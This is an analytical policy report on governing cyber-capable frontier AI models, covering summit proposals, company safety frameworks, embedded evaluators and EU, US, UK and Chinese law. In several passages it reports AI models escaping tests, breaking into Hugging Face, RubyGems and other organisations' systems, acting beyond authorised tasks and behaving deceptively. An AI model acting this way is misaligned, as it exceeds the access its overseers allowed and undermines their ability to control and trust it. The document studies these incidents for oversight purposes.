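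The framework he described would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. It would also help countries put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop it within a year, which would be quick for a negotiation that had not begun. A secretary-general cannot oblige member states to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep them to the timetable.

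Guterres also came close to saying that existing institutions are inadequate. In a conversation with the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, he said that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "today not adequately equipped" for this. He still thought the UN should lead the response because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

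The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is separate from Guterres's appeal. According to Xinhua, the document asks governments, businesses, banks and charitable foundations to spend more on helping countries in the Global South develop their own AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. These requests, mainly for money and equipment, would help countries test and use models but would not restrict what any developer may release.

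Capacity was a prominent topic because many countries are starting from almost nothing. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. A UN scientific panel had just reported that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Tests run in English in London or Washington may miss these failures.

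Mottley wanted something more forceful. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. A buyer could write that condition into a contract without waiting for a treaty, though Barbados alone is a small customer. The switch also wouldn't stop an attacker abroad who used a different copy of the model.

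In a video message to the summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. This was one of the few proposals that would penalize a company for refusing, but it needs a larger market to work.

### Six different complaints

The officials' complaints are about six different gaps, and different people would have to act to close each one.

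| What is missing | Who said so | What would supply it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | Signatories of both Calls, Guterres | Common standards and compulsory tests before release | National lawmakers, then states together |
| An authority to apply the rules | Guterres, Mottley and, more cautiously, the September signatories | A body that can check compliance, or a government's right to cut off a model | UN members, or a government as regulator or customer |
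| Technical capacity | Guterres, Mottley, the September signatories | Trained evaluators, computing power and money | Richer states, companies and foundations |
| Access to the models | Nagel, Macron, eurozone finance ministers | Permission to use or inspect restricted models | The developer and the US government |
| Defenses | Georgieva, Lagarde | Patches, exercises and budgets for them | Banks, software makers and finance ministries |
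| Cooperation between states | Georgieva, Lagarde, Guterres, signatories of both Calls | Shared incident reports and a standing forum | Governments, including those of the US and China |

Lack of access is the complaint that could be resolved fastest. Eurozone finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what Mythos had found. In June, Macron said at the G7 summit of large democracies that he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Anthropic could have satisfied Nagel in April by giving the Bundesbank an account, provided the US government did not object. But that would not have protected a bank in Sri Lanka or created any rule for the next developer.

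Wider access also makes it harder to keep such models out of the wrong hands, because every new institution with an account is another place where an outsider might get in. Unauthorised users had reportedly reached Mythos by late April, even though only a small group of organisations had permission to use it, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. Nagel wanted both to prevent misuse and to widen access. That may be possible, but somebody has to vet the new users and monitor what they do.

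Banks can improve their defenses without any agreement about AI. A bank that patches its systems and practises recovering from an attack is safer against any attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model that no treaty could recall. Georgieva's and Lagarde's advice is therefore the easiest to follow without American or Chinese consent. But their warnings are weaker evidence than they seem that the world lacks a framework for frontier models, because the strictness of AI laws doesn't determine how well the financial system is defended. Such laws could still help. Defenders have struggled to install fixes as fast as AI finds flaws, and a rule that delayed a model's release would give them more time.

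A country can have rules without authority, or the reverse. AISI's evaluators are skilled enough to test the world's most capable models but can't stop a release. A government that bought models on Mottley's terms could switch them off, though it might have nobody able to tell when it should. Von der Leyen's signature on the September Call shows a similar gap at the international level. Her Commission already has legal powers over general-purpose models sold in the EU, so she presumably wanted the Call to bring cooperation beyond Europe's borders.

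Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the missing authority more exactly than most of the officials did. It proposed letting regulators test a model before its developer makes it widely available, and block its release if the risk is unacceptable. To protect innovation, developers could still train and test models as they liked. The regulators' power would not have covered OpenAI's July accident, which happened before any release. The same article said in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen a wide release. The American export-control order two months later suggests that this claim was too broad.

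Of the six complaints, the officials agree most on the lack of cooperation, and Georgieva is the most doubtful that anyone will remedy it. States could make a modest start by sharing incident reports, which would not require a new institution. Sharing reports would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face had to announce a break-in without knowing whose model was responsible.

### The officials who disagree

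The most important opposition comes from the US government, which set out its position in a national policy framework for artificial intelligence in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Just Security, which is hostile to the document, says its aim is to dissuade Congress from overseeing the development of frontier models and to override state laws that would do so. The two states with such laws, California and New York, require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do but do not let regulators halt a release.

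The main reason is competition with China. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he heard the American president saying, "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." Støre is not neutral, since he wants more regulation, but Just Security gives the same reason and calls the goal understandable. The argument has some merit. A rule binding American companies would not have stopped the Chinese developer DeepSeek from publishing a model's weights in January 2025. If the rule slowed American companies, Chinese ones would have more time to catch up, and their models would be no less dangerous. A single national policy would also spare developers from following a different law in every state.

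The strength of this case depends on how much the rules would slow anyone down. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, so a compulsory test need not take long. A model that failed could face a much longer delay, which the administration would have to weigh against the harm of releasing it. The framework's approach was also chosen before the public knew that a model could do what Mythos Preview did.

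Judging by its later actions, the administration seems to object to standing rules and outside oversight more than to control by Washington. In June it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. At the G7 summit Macron welcomed the admission that frontier models could be dangerous but called the measure "strictly nationalist", as SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the same summit that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, and that technology companies should not have to handle AI safety alone.

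On September 29, executives of the largest AI companies and President Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a sharply critical essay. Görgen also points out that OpenAI had confirmed days earlier that its agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies in the middle of the year. Of the seven functions, the commitment leaves verification and enforcement to the companies.

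China, the world's other leading AI power, takes a different position. It did not sign the September Call, but it is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If China accepted rules and let others check its compliance, the argument that regulation would only help China would be much weaker. But being open to UN oversight commits China to very little until somebody specifies what the overseers could inspect.

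## What do companies' own safety policies and restricted releases achieve?

For now, the company that builds a frontier model usually decides whether to release it. The large developers decide under a company safety framework, a published policy on what they will test for and what they will do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Laws in California and the EU now require developers to have such a document, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy those laws, but developers still write the contents.

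### From test to release

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI tests a new model for a few kinds of dangerous ability, including hacking, and compares the results with two thresholds. If the model reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If it reaches the upper one, Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

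OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its tests showed large advances in coding and hacking, and on the evening of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on this uncertainty without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold. It then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face was part of the reason for the pause.

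Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before it releases a model that has reached one, its staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A "corporate governance body" must approve the safety case, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

Anthropic used to work in much the same way but now relies more on periodic reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to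 go ahead.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | What follows | Who decides | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 text) | High: the model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. Critical: it produces zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
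| Google DeepMind (threshold as worded in September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | A safety case before general release | A corporate governance body | The company judges for itself what risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic (July 2026 text) | None | No automatic step for cyber capability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

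The gap in Anthropic's row is surprising, since Anthropic built the model that alarmed the finance officials. Two of the four thresholds in its policy concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic says it limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other risks elsewhere. But if Georgieva is right that a model like Mythos could destroy the financial system, cyberattacks would seem to meet that description.

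OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyber thresholds in words rather than test scores, so someone has to judge what counts as a "hardened" target or a "severe" scale. The apparent disagreement between Irregular and OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on one such word.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview on 7 April. Five days earlier, the company had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, which it described as clarifying a freedom it already had. So one of the best-known acts of restraint by an AI company depended on its managers' discretion.

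Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected others to have similar models before long, perhaps including people not committed to using them safely, so it wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners, and bank supervisors elsewhere soon complained that their banks had been left out.

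Glasswing grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the beginning of June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. The company had consulted the US government and open-source maintainers about the expansion.

Partners could repair flaws in their own products. Anthropic reported flaws in other people's code privately to the maintainers under the 90-day convention. Repair was much slower than discovery. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. VulnCheck's November count gives a similar share, though it covers a different set of flaws and may miss some repairs. The restriction therefore gave maintainers more time to make repairs, but they were mostly unable to use it.

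The restricted release did not gain much time either, since a second developer's model had matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within a month. Even a month was useful, though, for software that Apple or Microsoft could patch and distribute to users within weeks. The head start was least useful to volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time, and much of the world's infrastructure depends on their work.

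By October, Anthropic had moved from restricting the model to restricting what most customers could do with it. The models it sold to everyone, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, blocked most cyber work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with fewer blocks, for which security professionals could apply. Each level included Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the withheld model. Vetting users relies less on how requests are worded, but it can also fail, as it did when outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos in April.

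OpenAI also released its models to the public with restrictions on their use. In mid-November, seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model by AISI's tests.

### Evidence that the policies bind

The clearest case of a safety policy stopping a company from doing what it wanted is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

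OpenAI probably lost something by giving up a planned product at a time of fierce competition, but the loss was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. The decision concerned the model's own behaviour rather than what a customer might do with it, so it is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can block a release, but weaker evidence that its cyber threshold can.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a more direct test of the cyber threshold, because OpenAI released it despite rating it Critical. The release did not break OpenAI's policy, which allows a model with that rating to be sold if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI relies on the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors accounts it considers risky, and vets the security specialists who receive fuller access. In OpenAI's own tests, the model still complied with some harmful requests, and the policy does not say how many would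 be too many. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed its procedure, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether its decision was right.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help attackers or to take unauthorised actions itself, such as hacking. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. He called such delays costly and said this one could last longer if the company was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

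These delays show that safety staff at both companies have some influence, but not how either company would behave if a rival were about to take its customers. Both companies' policies address that situation. OpenAI's clause on rivals without comparable safeguards drew criticism when it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had actually changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

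Anthropic's equivalent applies to models able to automate AI research. The company promises to delay such a model as needed if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and its own are weaker. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, including the more likely one in which several companies are level and at least one of them is careless.

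### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release, often with limited access, information and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Such tests also come too late to catch accidents during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument using the Hugging Face break-in, which no test of a finished product could have caught. The point about timing is hard to dispute, although Apollo Research is a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour and stands to gain from the arrangement it recommends.

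In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks.

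Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first results suggest that redaction can still hide a great deal. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this study Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it had described three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it could and could not discuss, but readers had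 to take much of its reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and expects to test its monitoring systems.
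- Transluce, a research nonprofit, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug its training.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may also request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work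 an essential part of the agreement.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, welcomed the program as a voluntary step but agreed that it did not meet the pledge.

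Even generous access would leave the evaluators dependent on the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR shares a building with some AI company staff, and it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a client, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. The comparison with bank inspectors fails on that last point, because a bank cannot remove its inspectors and their employer can punish the bank.

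OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use. They could help prevent another accident like July's, but they leave a further gap for cyber-capable models because they do not show how well OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal with a paid account.

### Companies as their own rule-makers

The main objection is that developers write the rules, decide whether they have met them, and change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example, because the company publishes every version. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious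 recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

A smaller change in 2024 happened in a similar way. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. The company's reason was sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, and it disclosed the missed deadline itself. But a company with an outside regulator would have had to ask for the extension.

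On 18 August, eleven days after announcing that a model might have reached the top threshold in its safety framework, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company could have good reasons to do this, because it learns what a threshold should require only when a model gets close to it, but that is also when the temptation to loosen the rules is greatest. Google DeepMind has faced milder criticism. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, judges that version an improvement overall but finds its new section on governance thin and outside accountability limited.

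Anthropic defends its retreat by arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is reasonable, and a promise that a company expects to break has little value. But the argument also supports the critics, because it implies that voluntary restraint will fail under enough competition. Anthropic accepts this, and its policy states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei now wants legislation that would let a federal body order pauses.

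The best reply to the objection is that companies act faster and know more than any regulator. OpenAI went from an internal conclusion about Astra to a public warning overnight. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before most of the officials who later worried about it had heard of it. AISI, by contrast, depends on developers for access and published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra only after the launch. A threshold written into law in 2024 would very likely have been out of date by 2026. Anthropic revised its policy five times in 2026, faster than any legislature could, but the same flexibility let it drop its promise to pause.

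However, companies do not always know what their own models are doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered this in its records of past security tests, which it searched only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

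Developers know more about their models than officials do and can act faster. Those are good reasons to let them make the first decision about a model, but not enough to justify giving them the final say. Aircraft makers also know more about their planes than officials do and can ground a design faster, but an aviation authority can still overrule them.

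## What powers do existing laws give governments over a dangerous model?

The European Commission can now keep a frontier model off the EU market over its developer's objections, though it has not yet done so. Chinese regulators can also keep a model from the public, but their rules mostly concern the content it might generate. American and British officials are limited to disclosure rules, consumer protection law, persuasion and, in the American case, export controls.

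### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their misuse or failure could do harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models based on their tested abilities, number of users or access to tools. The rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU.

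*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires these developers to test the model, including by attacking it themselves, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its hardware against intruders. If something goes seriously wrong, they must tell the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, "without undue delay".

The EU AI Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Most of the relevant developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a Code of Practice that fills in some of the detail, and those that haven't must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model in the EU and may release it only if they find the risk acceptable, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm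 CMS. A regulator can now challenge the developer's judgment. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. *Article 93* says it may "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring such a request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

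The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission's access to a model to include the source code, the weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. METR has much of this access at Anthropic, but only for as long as Anthropic agrees. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but it may count against the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models.

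The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. But neither Article 93 nor Article 101 of the Act mentions emergency orders, so a company could argue in court that the Commission gave itself this power without the legislators' approval.

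### Four months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the enforcement powers over frontier models in place (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, published by the Future of Life Institute).

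On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones with which the office was not already in informal contact. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

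The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

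So far, the Commission has asked questions. Four months is not long for a regulator, and the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". But one case already suggests that the reporting duty is weak. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. The incident became public in September because researchers described it.

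### Models that nobody has released

The OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was never put on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, treats as open the broader question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

The European Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 of the AI Act supports this, since it covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. The Act's preamble exempts some models used only internally, but according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

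The opposing argument starts from the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment of sale. Another definition covers a company's own use of an AI system, but only "in the Union", which does not obviously include an American developer's servers in the United States. The research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is a stretch to apply that exception to a test that reached real systems only by accident.

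These provisions could be reconciled if a developer becomes responsible for how it developed a model once it sells it. The Commission could then punish careless testing of a model that later reached European customers, but not of a prototype the company shut down. The officials preparing the investigations seem to take a broader view. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the investigations said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court would probably have to decide which reading is right. It might also have to consider that the Hugging Face break-in took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

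Even for a model on sale, the Commission's strongest power has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could respond to a restriction by saying it had shut the model down and was using a different one. He suggested that regulators could instead demand specific safeguards, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer fixes the problem. A withdrawal also covers only the EU market. CMS doubts that the Act would apply if somebody abroad used a model unavailable in Europe to attack European systems.

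The Commission may also be short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser. But a regulator that wants to overrule OpenAI on whether a model is safe needs staff who can run the tests and defend the results in court.

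### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

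SB 53 gives some legal force to the promises companies make in their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. CMS calls the maximum fine "hardly a major disincentive". For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, it is less than an hour's revenue.

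The Californian law is clearer than the European one about developers' internal use of their models. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. The office cannot order a developer to change anything.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53.

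New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Like California's law, it is about disclosure, but it has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed that prohibition. California's law also followed a failed proposal to control releases. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

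### Federal powers in the United States

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by April 2026, when Just Security reported that bills had repeatedly stalled in committee. The closest thing to a federal rule was President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal California's SB 53, but companies may be slower to invest in complying with a law that the federal government is trying to overturn.

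The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been more active. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

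The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test applies to models of any size. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had built with users' pictures, and in a 2023 settlement it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC could therefore seek an order taking a frontier model out of use, although a company that refused to settle could fight the case for years.

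Consumer law is also poorly suited to dangerous models. Regulators can act much more easily against a developer that misleads customers about its safeguards than against one that openly says its model can break into networks. A first offence usually carries no fine, because the penalties apply when a company breaks an FTC order. Because a broken promise can count as deception, developers' lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague safety policies.

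A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further than the state laws. Introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would outlaw AI that greatly surpasses human ability, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the state laws, it would apply to a model before its release. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is aimed specifically at hacking, and a model could be dangerous to banks without being superintelligent or able to improve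 itself.

### Britain and China

The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still tests them only with the developers' consent. Criminal law covers some misuse. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking, punishable by up to two years in prison. A prosecutor would struggle to use this against a company that sells a general-purpose model with safeguards and monitors its customers, but could use it much more easily against somebody who sells a model adapted for criminals.

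China controls release more tightly. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and since January 2026 fines under the amended Cybersecurity Law have reached 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. But the assessments largely cover content, such as forbidden political statements and discrimination, so a model could meet those content requirements and still be very good at hacking.

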